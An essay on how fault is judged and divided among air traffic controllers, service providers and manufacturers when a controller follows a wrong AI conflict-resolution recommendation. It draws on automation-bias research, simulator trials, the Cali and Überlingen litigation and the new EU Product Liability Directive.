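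One way to reduce the distortion is to give the training material to several controllers who have not heard about the occurrence and ask which errors they would expect from the tool. If none mentions slow climbs, it is hard to argue that their colleague should have foreseen one. A service provider can also collect evidence in advance, for example by asking its controllers every few months what the tool takes into account and when they would distrust it. The answers would date from before anyone knew the outcome, but they could help the prosecution as easily as the defence.

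## Whether the controller could have caught the error

A controller who knows a tool's weaknesses well may still have no realistic chance of noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong. The next step is therefore to compare the controller with competent colleagues who have the same traffic, screen and amount of time.

Whether the controller could have caught the error depends partly on the kind of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists several ways conflict-resolution software can fail. The software may receive incorrect information, make wrong predictions, solve one conflict but create another, or lack information that the controller has. A controller can see a new conflict with a third aircraft on the screen, but may see no sign there of incorrect wind data.

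### Automation bias and complacency

A controller who relies too much on the tool can fail to catch even a visible error. Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, while automation bias means accepting its output despite contrary evidence. Suppose a tool recommends a climb to 36,000 feet while another aircraft is crossing at 35,000. A complacent controller accepts the recommendation without looking at the other aircraft's altitude. A controller with automation bias sees the altitude but concludes that the tool must have allowed for it.

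Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat reduced vigilance as part of automation bias rather than as a separate problem of complacency. One of their examples is Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who wrote after testing Autopilot that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while immersed in emails and calls. Under a narrower definition of automation bias, his inattention would count as complacency. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect directions, as when a controller accepts a wrong recommendation.

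The difference between complacency and bias can matter in court. A complacent controller who had time for a routine check has a weak excuse for not making one. But a controller handling a dozen aircraft has to ration attention, and checking equipment less often when it has rarely failed is partly sensible. A controller who saw the contradictory evidence and followed the tool anyway is harder to defend, because a prosecutor can argue that they noticed the danger. The defence would have to show that it was reasonable to think the software had better data.

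Neither term by itself proves fault or excuses the controller, since a common human failing can still be careless. An investigator who diagnoses automation bias only because the controller accepted a wrong recommendation is reasoning in a circle, as a careful controller might have accepted it too. To show that reliance on the tool was the problem, the investigator has to know whether people catch the same error more often without it.

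### Early trials with working controllers

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) compared how experienced controllers performed with and without an automated aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. They simulated "free flight", in which pilots have more freedom to choose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

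The type of failure also seems to matter. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers did somewhat worse with an aid that tended to miss conflicts than with one that tended to give false alarms, although the difference was only marginal. The same two researchers published another study with certified controllers in 2010. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, an analysis for the FAA, calculated how much the aids in that study helped:

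- **An aid that flagged two-thirds of the conflicts and gave no false alarms:** controllers performed almost exactly as they did without it (a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant).
- **An aid that flagged every conflict, but a quarter of whose alerts were false:** controllers performed moderately better than without it (0.49 standard deviations).

A controller loses a few seconds checking a false alarm but may overlook a conflict that the aid misses. A wrong recommendation probably resembles the missed conflict, because the screen shows an apparent solution.

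Rein and colleagues also combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies in several fields, and estimated that an aid has to be right about 65 per cent of the time before it improves performance, though the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 72 per cent. Any tool in operational use should be right much more often than that, but the figure describes average performance, and a court has to judge a single event. The controller may be right that the tool made this conflict harder to see even if the provider is right that it made the unit safer.

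These aids only detected conflicts. In the early 2020s the European project MAHALO tested a tool that recommended how to resolve them. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, of whom 32 provided usable data. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand. Some weeks later they received recommended headings. Some were based on their own earlier solutions, some came from a model trained on the whole group's solutions, and some came from a model that ignored their preferences and optimised the flight paths. Controllers could accept a heading, modify it or change the aircraft's altitude instead, and the Swedish group could also reject it.

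The researchers varied how closely the recommendations matched each controller's style but did not plant wrong ones, so the results are little help in estimating how many errors controllers catch. In an earlier project that Westin and colleagues describe, sixteen controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions and accepted them more often and faster than other advice. A tool trained to imitate a unit's controllers could therefore produce wrong recommendations that look familiar and get less scrutiny. The pattern was less consistent in MAHALO, where the Italian group liked the optimised headings best in one of the two traffic scenarios.

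A newer European project, JARVIS, has tested a conflict-resolution tool trained on real controllers' decisions. Eight controllers, all with more than ten years' experience, each tried this tool, a second tool based on expert judgement, and conflict detection alone. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, the organisers considered it too early to report results. By early December 2026, apparently nobody had published a trial from 2025 or 2026 in which licensed controllers received deliberately wrong recommendations from a machine-learned tool.

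### What happens when a usually reliable aid fails

The best recent figures come from simplified simulations at the University of Western Australia. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues divided 192 participants among four set-ups. Some had an aid that highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the participant to resolve them. Others had a solver that resolved conflicts automatically, and others had both. The automation failed only once. The table compares each group with the solver-only group.

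| Aids on the screen | What failed | Participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | Solver | (Basis for comparison) |
| Highlighting and solver | Solver only | 8 percentage points fewer, and the others noticed 23.6 seconds sooner |
| Highlighting and solver | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |

Working highlights helped participants notice that the solver had failed. But when the highlighting failed, many more participants missed the conflict. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied on the highlights to know where to look. The 23.6-second difference is long enough for two airliners approaching head-on to lose the usual 5 nautical miles of separation.

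Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied the conditions in which people miss automation failures. They trained 204 students to control a sector with about eight aircraft at a time. Half of the students had a highlighting aid and half had an automatic solver. Each student faced 30 conflicts over 90 minutes, and both aids dealt correctly with 24 of them and failed on six. The simulation paused every three minutes so that the students could rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation.

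Students with the solver took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they caught. Workload mattered more, and for each point it rose above a student's own average, the odds of catching one of these conflicts fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally catches 80 per cent of them would catch about 70 per cent at one point above average and about 57 per cent at two points above. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect.

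Students were more likely to catch the failures when they trusted the automation more than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that greater trust may reflect a better sense of when the aid will work, but in their earlier experiment, more trust tended to go with slower reactions. A controller's remark that "I trust this tool" is therefore poor evidence that the controller was less likely to notice its errors.

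The results of the two Australian experiments seem to conflict on highlighting, which did worst in one and slightly better than the solver in the other. The number of failures may explain this, because people who have seen an aid fail several times have learned to look at aircraft it has not highlighted, while those who met a single failure had no such warning. An operational tool should fail far less often than one time in five, so the experiment with a single failure is probably closer to a controller's situation.

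Neither experiment can be used to calculate how likely a controller in a real case was to catch the error. Licensed controllers have far more practice than students, but they also handle heavier traffic. In both experiments the aid failed to deal with a conflict, which is different from giving a wrong recommendation that the controller then follows. The results are more useful for identifying what to investigate: how busy and how tired the controller was, what the display highlighted, and how often the tool had failed before.

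### Do explanations help people reject wrong recommendations?

In research outside aviation, explanations have generally made people more willing to follow AI advice but not much better at spotting its errors. A claimant may argue that a controller had every opportunity to see what was wrong with a recommendation because the display explained it, but this research gives that argument little support.

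In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, although it was no more likely to be correct. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

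Written explanations improved the participants' accuracy, but they mainly made people follow the advice more often. If advice is right three times in four, following it more often improves the average result even if nobody gets better at detecting errors. A service provider could test an explanation in a controllers' tool, find that decisions improved on average, and mistakenly conclude that controllers can now catch wrong recommendations.

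Mishra and colleagues also review earlier work. A meta-analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Other studies found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, although inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers in particular. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design, found that neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, but that showing the AI's confidence helped. However, a confidence figure would not help with every error. If the software has the wrong weight for an aircraft, it may display high confidence in a climb that the aircraft cannot manage.

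Most trials in air traffic control have not measured whether controllers catch wrong recommendations. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested a conflict solver on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. One display showed only the proposed solution, while another added heatmaps showing which alternative paths were safe. The heatmaps lowered participants' workload, as measured from brain activity, and made them more willing to use the tool. Lower workload could leave a controller with more capacity to notice an error, but it could also mean the controller is checking less. The researchers did not measure how many wrong solutions participants caught.

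MAHALO's results were more encouraging. Its simplest display showed the recommended heading as a line. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also stated in words the separation the tool was aiming for. Adding information had no overall effect on how controllers responded, though it sometimes made them accept the advice less. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose preferred separation was close to the tool's typically left the separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation apparently helped the second group see that the tool was aiming for a distance they did not want. Spotting a difference in preference is easier than spotting an error, but it requires the same kind of information. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help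 users understand a system, which will not always make them agree with it.

Controllers could also criticise a tool's reasoning when Project Bluebird showed it in their own terms. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two software agents handle simulated traffic. Neither agent was built with machine learning. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. In one case the controllers saw that an agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although it was only 12 knots faster and would take 25 minutes to close a gap of 5 nautical miles. The controllers found the more complex agent, which displayed full plans for every aircraft, harder to interpret.

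These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching rather than controlling. The error they found was also one of excessive caution, which endangers nobody. In principle, the same display could reveal a dangerous error by showing the controller that the agent had left out an aircraft that mattered. But the marks resemble the highlighting in Bowden and colleagues' experiment, and a controller might pay less attention to an aircraft because it is unmarked.

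How much an explanation counts against a controller depends partly on whether it would have looked different if the recommendation had been correct. "This climb will pass 3,000 feet above the crossing traffic" looks the same whether or not the aircraft can climb that fast. "Assumed climb rate: 2,000 feet per minute" is much more useful if the aircraft's label shows 1,000, because the controller can compare the two. Mishra and colleagues similarly cite research suggesting that what matters is whether people can verify a claim independently. A controller who accepted a fluent but uninformative explanation did what most people seem to do.

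### The substitution test

Safety specialists use the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s, to judge whether someone else with comparable training and experience would have acted differently, given what was known at the time. If that person would probably have done the same, it makes little sense to blame the individual.

The simplest test is to describe the situation to a few of the controller's colleagues and ask what they would have done. Their answers are unreliable because they can infer from the question that something went wrong, and they may want to protect the controller or to think that they would have done better. A blind replay in a simulator avoids most of these problems.

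The organisers reconstruct the traffic, radio calls, weather and display from the recordings, using the version of the software that was in use at the time. They start the replay ten or fifteen minutes before the wrong recommendation, so that participants can form their own picture of the traffic. They place the replay within a longer session with many ordinary recommendations, so that it doesn't stand out. If the controller was busy, the replay should be no quieter, because workload affects how many errors people catch.

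Participants need the same qualifications as the controller, the same training on the tool and similar experience with it. Someone independent should draw their names by lot, because a service provider that wants to blame the controller might choose its best people, and a union might choose sympathetic ones. Participants must not know the outcome, or even that the session concerns an occurrence. In a small unit, where everyone may have heard about the occurrence, changing the call signs may be enough to stop them recognising it. Otherwise, the organisers can use controllers from another unit with the same tool and give them time to learn the sector. The MAHALO researchers rotated their map to stop participants recognising repeated scenarios, but rotating it here would take away a controller's familiarity with the sector.

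The organisers decide beforehand what counts as catching the error. For example, a participant might have to reject or change the recommendation, or correct the instruction in time to preserve separation. A participant who accepts the turn and corrects it ten seconds later has caught the error if that was soon enough. The people who score the recordings should not know what the original controller did.

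To test whether the tool made the error more likely, other controllers can handle the same traffic without its recommendation. Suppose eight out of ten controllers accept the wrong turn when the tool recommends it, but only one out of ten chooses a similarly dangerous turn without the tool. The tool has then made the error much more likely, and attention shifts to the people who designed and introduced it. If eight out of ten also get into the same conflict without the tool, the traffic itself was difficult. Controllers sometimes overlook an aircraft in plain view even when no AI is involved.

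With few participants, the estimated share of colleagues who would miss the error is imprecise. If three out of three miss it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from 29 to 100 per cent. If eight out of ten miss it, the interval is 44 to 97 per cent, and if eighteen out of twenty do, it is 68 to 99 per cent. Three colleagues are therefore too few to settle a disputed case, but a unit may not be able to spare twenty.

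A replay also tends to exaggerate how many people would have caught the error, because participants know that someone is observing them and have not just spent months watching the tool give good advice in this traffic. If most of them still miss the error, that is strong evidence for the controller, but if most catch it, the evidence against the controller is weaker than it looks.

### What a court can do with the result

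The substitution test fits the definition of just culture well because both refer to experience and training. An employer who finds that most of a controller's colleagues would have accepted the same recommendation has little reason to punish the controller for accepting it.

In a negligence case, the replay result is evidence of common practice, which a court can still find careless, so it matters how the participants missed the error. Suppose eight out of ten accepted a wrong turn. If the recordings show that they looked at the nearby aircraft, compared the tracks and still saw nothing wrong, it is difficult to say what more the original controller should have done. If all eight clicked "accept" within a second while the conflicting aircraft was plainly visible, the result shows widespread neglect, and a court could hold that all of them fell below the standard, especially if a check would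 have taken five seconds and nobody was busy. Eye-tracking during the replay and an interview straight afterwards can help distinguish these cases.

The original controller's recordings need the same examination. If the other eight checked the traffic and the original controller did not, their result is a weaker defence on breach. It could still help on causation, because it suggests that a check would not have revealed the error.

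If only two out of ten controllers miss the error, a controller who missed it is in the minority but not necessarily incompetent. Perhaps every controller in the unit would miss it about one time in five, and this one was unlucky. Just culture would normally treat such a lapse as an honest mistake. Civil courts can be stricter, because a professional who is careful on most days can still be negligent on one occasion. But the lapse would be hard to call gross negligence if a fifth of the controller's colleagues would have made it under observation.

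How the parties organise the replay will affect how much weight it gets. American federal judges can exclude expert evidence if the method is unreliable, and a replay that the defence ran with the controller's friends would be easy to challenge. It would be better for both sides to agree on the participants, the scoring and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and to disclose every run. Otherwise a party could repeat the replay with new groups until one gave the result it wanted.

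## Dividing fault among controller, service provider and manufacturer

If most of a controller's colleagues would have accepted the same wrong recommendation, the people who designed, tested or introduced the tool probably contributed to the accident. They may have contributed even if the controller was careless, because finding one person negligent does not clear anyone else. In a claim for damages, the court then decides how much each of those at fault pays.

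### When several people cause one accident

Take again the tool that assumes every aircraft climbs at the typical rate for its type. Suppose the manufacturer knew this assumption fails for heavy aircraft but left that out of the manual. The service provider found two unsafe climbs in its logs and warned nobody. The controller then accepted another climb without reading the slow rate on the aircraft's label, and two aircraft collided.

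Courts usually start by asking whether the accident would have happened without the fault in question. Here any one of a complete manual, a warning to staff or a look at the label would probably have prevented the collision, so the manufacturer, the service provider and the controller all caused it. The manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by proving that the controller should have noticed the slow climb.

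Causation is harder to prove when the fault was a failure to warn. The service provider may argue that a warning would have changed nothing because this controller was not reading labels. A court could look at other units that did receive a warning. If controllers there began to reject climbs for heavy aircraft, the provider's argument is weak.

A manufacturer may also argue that the controller's decision was an intervening act, meaning a new cause that ended the manufacturer's own responsibility. This argument rarely succeeds if the controller did what the manufacturer expected and accepted a recommendation that looked normal. It is more likely to succeed if the controller saw the conflict and issued the clearance anyway, or used the tool in a way the manual prohibited.

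### How courts divide the damages

Apportionment means dividing the damages according to each party's responsibility. There is no formula. English courts set the shares they find just and equitable, considering how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. The statute in Florida, whose law governed the Cali litigation described below, refers to "relative degrees of fault".

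Suppose a family's damages are €10 million, and a court holds the service provider 60 per cent responsible and the manufacturer 40 per cent. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full €10 million from either of them. If the service provider pays it all, it can recover €4 million from the manufacturer through a claim for contribution. Under purely several liability, each pays only its own share. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the service provider bears the €4 million loss under joint and several liability, but the family bears it under several liability.

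The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (1998) traces the common-law rule against contribution among wrongdoers to an English case of 1799. Florida kept that rule until 1975, so one wrongdoer could end up paying everyone's share of the damages.

American states still differ, which matters when the federal government has paid for an FAA controller's negligence and wants a manufacturer to share the cost. In 1974 a federal appeals court created a uniform rule for mid-air collisions, based on comparative fault, in a case where an airliner directed by federal controllers had collided with a small aircraft over Indiana. Another appeals court declined to adopt a uniform rule in 1985, and so did the Florida court in 1998.

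The controller and the service provider that employs them usually count as one party when fault is divided. According to the drafters' commentary on the American model law on contribution, it is fair to treat an employer and employee as a single share when the employee committed the wrong. If a court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the controller's carelessness and 40 per cent to poor training, the service provider normally pays 60 per cent of the damages.

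### Can the employer recover the money from the controller?

In theory, an English employer can recover damages from a negligent employee. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed a company to recover them from a lorry driver who had injured his father, a colleague. The company's insurers had brought the claim in its name. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

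The US government cannot recover from its controllers in this way, because the Supreme Court held in 1954 that the government has no right to reclaim from a negligent employee what it has paid under the Federal Tort Claims Act. German labour courts use a scale for ordinary employees, who pay nothing for slight negligence, part of the damage for medium negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence, though the courts may reduce the sum if it is out of proportion to the employee's pay. Controllers therefore rarely pay for their share of the fault themselves. The size of that share matters mainly to the service provider and the manufacturer, who are disputing large sums.

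### Cali: 75, 17 and 8 per cent

The litigation over American Airlines Flight 965 is the closest aviation precedent for dividing fault between people who accepted a computer's wrong output and the companies that supplied it. On 20 December 1995, the Boeing 757 hit a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Four passengers survived.

*Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, describes what happened in the cockpit. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, a few miles north of the airport. One of the pilots typed "R" into the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft along a programmed route. The computer displayed 12 waypoints, and the first was Romeo, about 132 miles to the north-east. Pilots had to verify the waypoint before selecting it, but this pilot selected Romeo without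 doing so. The aircraft, descending in the dark, turned left towards the mountains.

The crew noticed the turn and steered back towards the valley, but continued to descend. The captain also tuned in a wrong beacon frequency for a time. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet between the "R" entry and its return to a westerly course. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilots tried to climb but left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft crashed about 30 seconds later.

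American Airlines tried to make two suppliers pay part of the compensation for victims and families. The airline and its insurers had paid about $300 million by the time this claim came to trial. Jeppesen Sanderson had supplied the navigation database and charts, and Honeywell the computer. American complained that Jeppesen had stored the Rozo beacon in a different file from most beacons, so entering "R" did not find it although the charts suggested that it would. According to Flight International, American also alleged that the companies had knowingly left this defect "uncorrected and unannounced for a number of years". The suppliers' lawyers argued that the pilots could have called up the beacon properly and had simply made a mistake.

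The suppliers first argued that the claim was barred, because a judge had found that the pilots committed wilful misconduct and Florida law denies contribution to wilful wrongdoers. In February 1998 the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the claim go ahead, partly because American was liable only for its pilots' conduct and nothing suggested that the airline itself was at fault. The appeals court set aside the finding of wilful misconduct in 1999. It also held that the airline owed its passengers full compensation under the Warsaw Convention, the treaty on international air travel, and could pursue other wrongdoers separately.

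In June 2000, a Miami jury held American 75 per cent responsible for the Cali crash, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell 8 per cent, CBS News reported in *Jury*. The jury found that the two suppliers had produced a defective product. On a total of $300 million, American's share would be $225 million, Jeppesen's $51 million and Honeywell's $24 million, but the court still had to hold hearings on the actual sums. American said it agreed with the verdict, according to Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*.

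The suppliers had to bear a quarter of the fault even though the pilot had skipped a compulsory check, which is the most useful part of the verdict for a controller. It shows that a manufacturer that supplies a misleading tool can still be held partly at fault when the user was careless.

The 75 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much fault a service provider would bear. The crew of Flight 965 had several opportunities to recover after the wrong entry. American's training told them to stop descending whenever they were unsure of their position, but they kept descending. A controller who accepts a wrong turn with 20 seconds left may have no second opportunity. But a controller who sees an aircraft turning the wrong way after an instruction, and does nothing for a minute, is in much the same position as the crew.

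### Überlingen: managers on trial

The collision over Überlingen on 1 July 2002 shows that an organisation can be at fault even when a controller's instruction led directly to the accident. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The controller, Peter Nielsen, noticed the conflict late and told the crew of the Russian passenger jet to descend, while their TCAS instruction was to climb. They descended, and so did the cargo crew, who were following their own TCAS instruction.

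Nielsen was working alone because a colleague was on a break, which management tolerated at night. Maintenance had affected the radar and communications. According to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*, the main telephone connection was out of order and nobody had told the neighbouring control centres. German controllers saw the danger but could not get through. Nielsen's warning came only 44 seconds before the collision.

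A relative of three of the victims killed Nielsen in 2004. Prosecutors later charged eight other Skyguide employees, some of whom blamed Nielsen for not following procedures. In September 2007, the court in Bülach convicted four of the eight. Three managers received suspended 12-month prison sentences, and the project leader for the maintenance work received a financial penalty of 13,500 francs. (DW also reported 90 days in jail, but it probably misunderstood a penalty of 90 daily units of 150 francs, which equals 13,500.) The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been on break, according to The Independent.

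The judges held that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision, and that the managers knew the repairs would make the work harder. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that the presiding judge refused to let any defendant rely on the argument that someone else could have prevented the disaster. Nobody appealed the judgment.

*The Überlingen Case*, a presentation by Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012) of Eurocontrol, treats the judgment as part of a shift in criminal blame from the people closest to an accident towards management. Of the German investigators' 19 recommendations, 11 concerned organisational weaknesses at Skyguide, which supports that reading of the accident. The judgment may not be part of a trend, though. Nielsen was dead, so the court never had to decide whether to convict him alongside his managers, and Swiss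 courts have since convicted individual controllers.

A manager who introduces an AI tool could make similar mistakes. If the tool lets one controller handle a sector that previously needed two, the second controller is no longer there to notice a wrong recommendation. If technicians switch off one of the tool's data sources overnight and nobody tells the controller, the recommendations may get worse without any visible change. In both cases, decisions that managers make well before the controller sees the recommendation affect how likely anyone is to catch an error.

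### Überlingen: the makers of TCAS

Relatives of 30 of the dead also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American companies behind the aircraft's TCAS equipment. American courts sent the case abroad, and courts in Barcelona, where the Russian jet had been due to land, heard it. Under a Hague convention, the Spanish judges applied the law of each company's home state, New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

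Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*, lists the three defects the families alleged. They claimed that TCAS should have reversed its orders once the Russian jet descended, but did not. They also claimed that the companies had known since 1995 of a weakness in the software for reversing orders and had not corrected it, and that the pilots' manual did not make clear that a TCAS order takes priority over a controller's instruction.

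| Court | Defects it accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2010 | The manual | About $10.5 million for 30 deaths |
| Appeal court, 2012 | The manual, the missing reversal and the uncorrected software | About $66.5 million, with the makers fully liable |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | The manual; the makers escaped liability for design that regulations prevented them from changing | Makers still liable, but ACSS's damages halved |

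All three courts treated the manual as a defect. Rodríguez Fernández reads the Supreme Court's judgment as also accepting that the missing reversal was a defect, and excusing the makers only for the software. The published summary of that judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), describes a broader excuse for the design.

The judges found that Swiss air traffic control had made numerous and serious mistakes, and that these were a relevant cause. ACSS therefore paid only half the damages, because Arizona law divides liability among everyone responsible, including those who are not in the lawsuit. Honeywell faced the same claim about the same kind of equipment but could not deduct the controllers' share, because New Jersey law did not allow it such a reduction for third parties who were not defendants.

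The court also rejected the makers' argument, which was in effect that TCAS had not caused the danger and had merely failed to remove it. It held that if a product exists to prevent harm that others might cause, its maker is liable when a defect stops it from doing so. The maker of an AI tool that recommends solutions to conflicts might try the same defence, and the same reasoning would apply.

The result on the manual matters even more for the controller. A tool can be defective because of what its manufacturer failed to explain, even if the software works as intended. If a manual doesn't mention that a tool ignores each aircraft's weight, a controller can use that omission to argue both that the error was not foreseeable and that the manufacturer should bear a large share of the fault.

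### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Suing the maker of an AI tool in the EU should become easier from 9 December 2026, when Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Under both the old and new rules, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence.

**Software.** Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a "product" under the old directive. The new one expressly includes it, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A service provider can itself be the manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a purchased tool outside the original maker's control, for example by retraining it on local traffic.

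A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, and cybersecurity requirements. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so, much as the Spanish judges did with TCAS. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates they control or by a lack of updates needed for safety.

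If a tool gives one unsafe recommendation in 2,000, it is unclear whether each unsafe one proves a defect. A manufacturer will say it doesn't, because no tool is perfect and controllers are supposed to check. A claimant will reply that the manufacturer knew controllers would often have no time to check and should have designed for that. I expect the claimant to do better if the errors occur in a recognisable group of cases, such as those involving heavy aircraft, which the manufacturer could have tested for or warned about.

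Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For an AI tool, that could include test results and earlier reports of similar errors. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

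In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it. This presumption may be the directive's most valuable change for a family that cannot examine a neural network. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

**Who may claim.** Only natural persons can claim under the directive, including injured passengers and the families of those who died. Airlines and service providers cannot use it to recover their own losses, such as the price of a destroyed aircraft. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a controller who became ill after a collision might also have a claim.

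A contribution to the damage by a third party, such as a controller, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A family can therefore recover full damages from the manufacturer without proving that anyone in the control room was careless. But the manufacturer can then seek contribution from the service provider under national law, and it will probably argue that the controller was negligent. The controller's conduct would then still come before a court, as the pilots' did in the Cali case, with a wealthy company trying to make it look as bad as possible.

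The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 rules still govern a tool in use before that date. A substantial modification after that date, possibly including a major model update, can bring the tool under the new rules. Lawyers will need to know which version was running and when the provider installed it.

Member states must adopt national laws implementing the directive by the same date. A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so if a country is late, a claimant there must rely mainly on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and have their own product liability laws.

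A tool that meets regulatory standards can still be defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, as the TCAS makers successfully argued about part of their design. A regulator's approval alone does not establish this defence if the rules would have allowed a safer version.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal has limited effect on controllers because, according to its recitals, the proposal was not meant to cover cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human then decided what to do.

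### Does automation move liability away from controllers?

ALIAS ("Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems") was a research project within SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. Its researchers argued in the early 2010s that liability would move from individual operators to organisations and manufacturers as automation grew. A court can find a person negligent only for a task they were performing. When a machine takes over the task, the court has to ask whether the machine was defective, or whether the organisation chose and supervised it properly.

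IFATCA points out that this also changes the evidence and the available defences. A case about a controller's negligence depends on what a careful colleague would have done, while a case about a defect depends on how the technology should have performed.

The argument fits tools that act by themselves better than tools that recommend. If software sends a clearance directly to an aircraft, there may be no human decision to examine. A recommendation leaves the controller to decide whether to accept it, and lawyers can still accuse the controller of deciding badly. Cali supports this, because the users of the computer still bore three-quarters of the fault.

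The ALIAS team also developed a method called the Legal Case, for use while a tool is still in development. It resembles a safety case, in which a company sets out evidence that a system is safe, but it deals with liability. It has four steps:

1. **Understand the tool and its context.** The team describes who does what, how much the tool automates, and which laws and procedures apply.
2. **Identify the liability issues.** It imagines failures and works out what a claimant could argue against each person or organisation, and how they could respond.
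3. **Address them.** It looks for changes in design, procedures, training, contracts or insurance that would produce a more acceptable division of liability, and discusses them with those affected.
4. **Collect the findings.** It writes a report that developers and managers can use before deciding whether to proceed.

For the climb tool, the second step would show that a controller could face blame for an assumption nobody had disclosed. In the third step, the manufacturer could display the assumed rate of climb beside the recommendation, and the service provider could teach controllers to compare it with the label. That would prevent some accidents and lawsuits. It would also increase the controller's responsibility, because the error would be visible.

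A Legal Case does not bind a court, and it can harm the organisation that commissioned it. If the report warned about heavy aircraft and the service provider did nothing, a claimant would have excellent evidence that the provider knew about the danger. This is a reason to act on the findings, but some managers may conclude that it is safer not to commission a Legal Case. More than a decade later, the matter is still unsettled. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, suggests that the failure to address liability may be the biggest neglected problem in the debate.

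### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish doubts that blame shifts as readily as control does when a task is automated. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the human nearest to a failure, even though that person had only limited control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but she argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system and its makers at the operator's expense.

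Suppose two aircraft collide after a controller accepts a wrong AI recommendation. The controller is a natural candidate for blame because their voice is on the recording, they gave the instruction seconds before the collision, and the manual probably makes them responsible for separation. The decision to train the software on ordinary summer traffic may also have contributed, but it is harder to trace because it was made years earlier in a meeting that nobody recorded.

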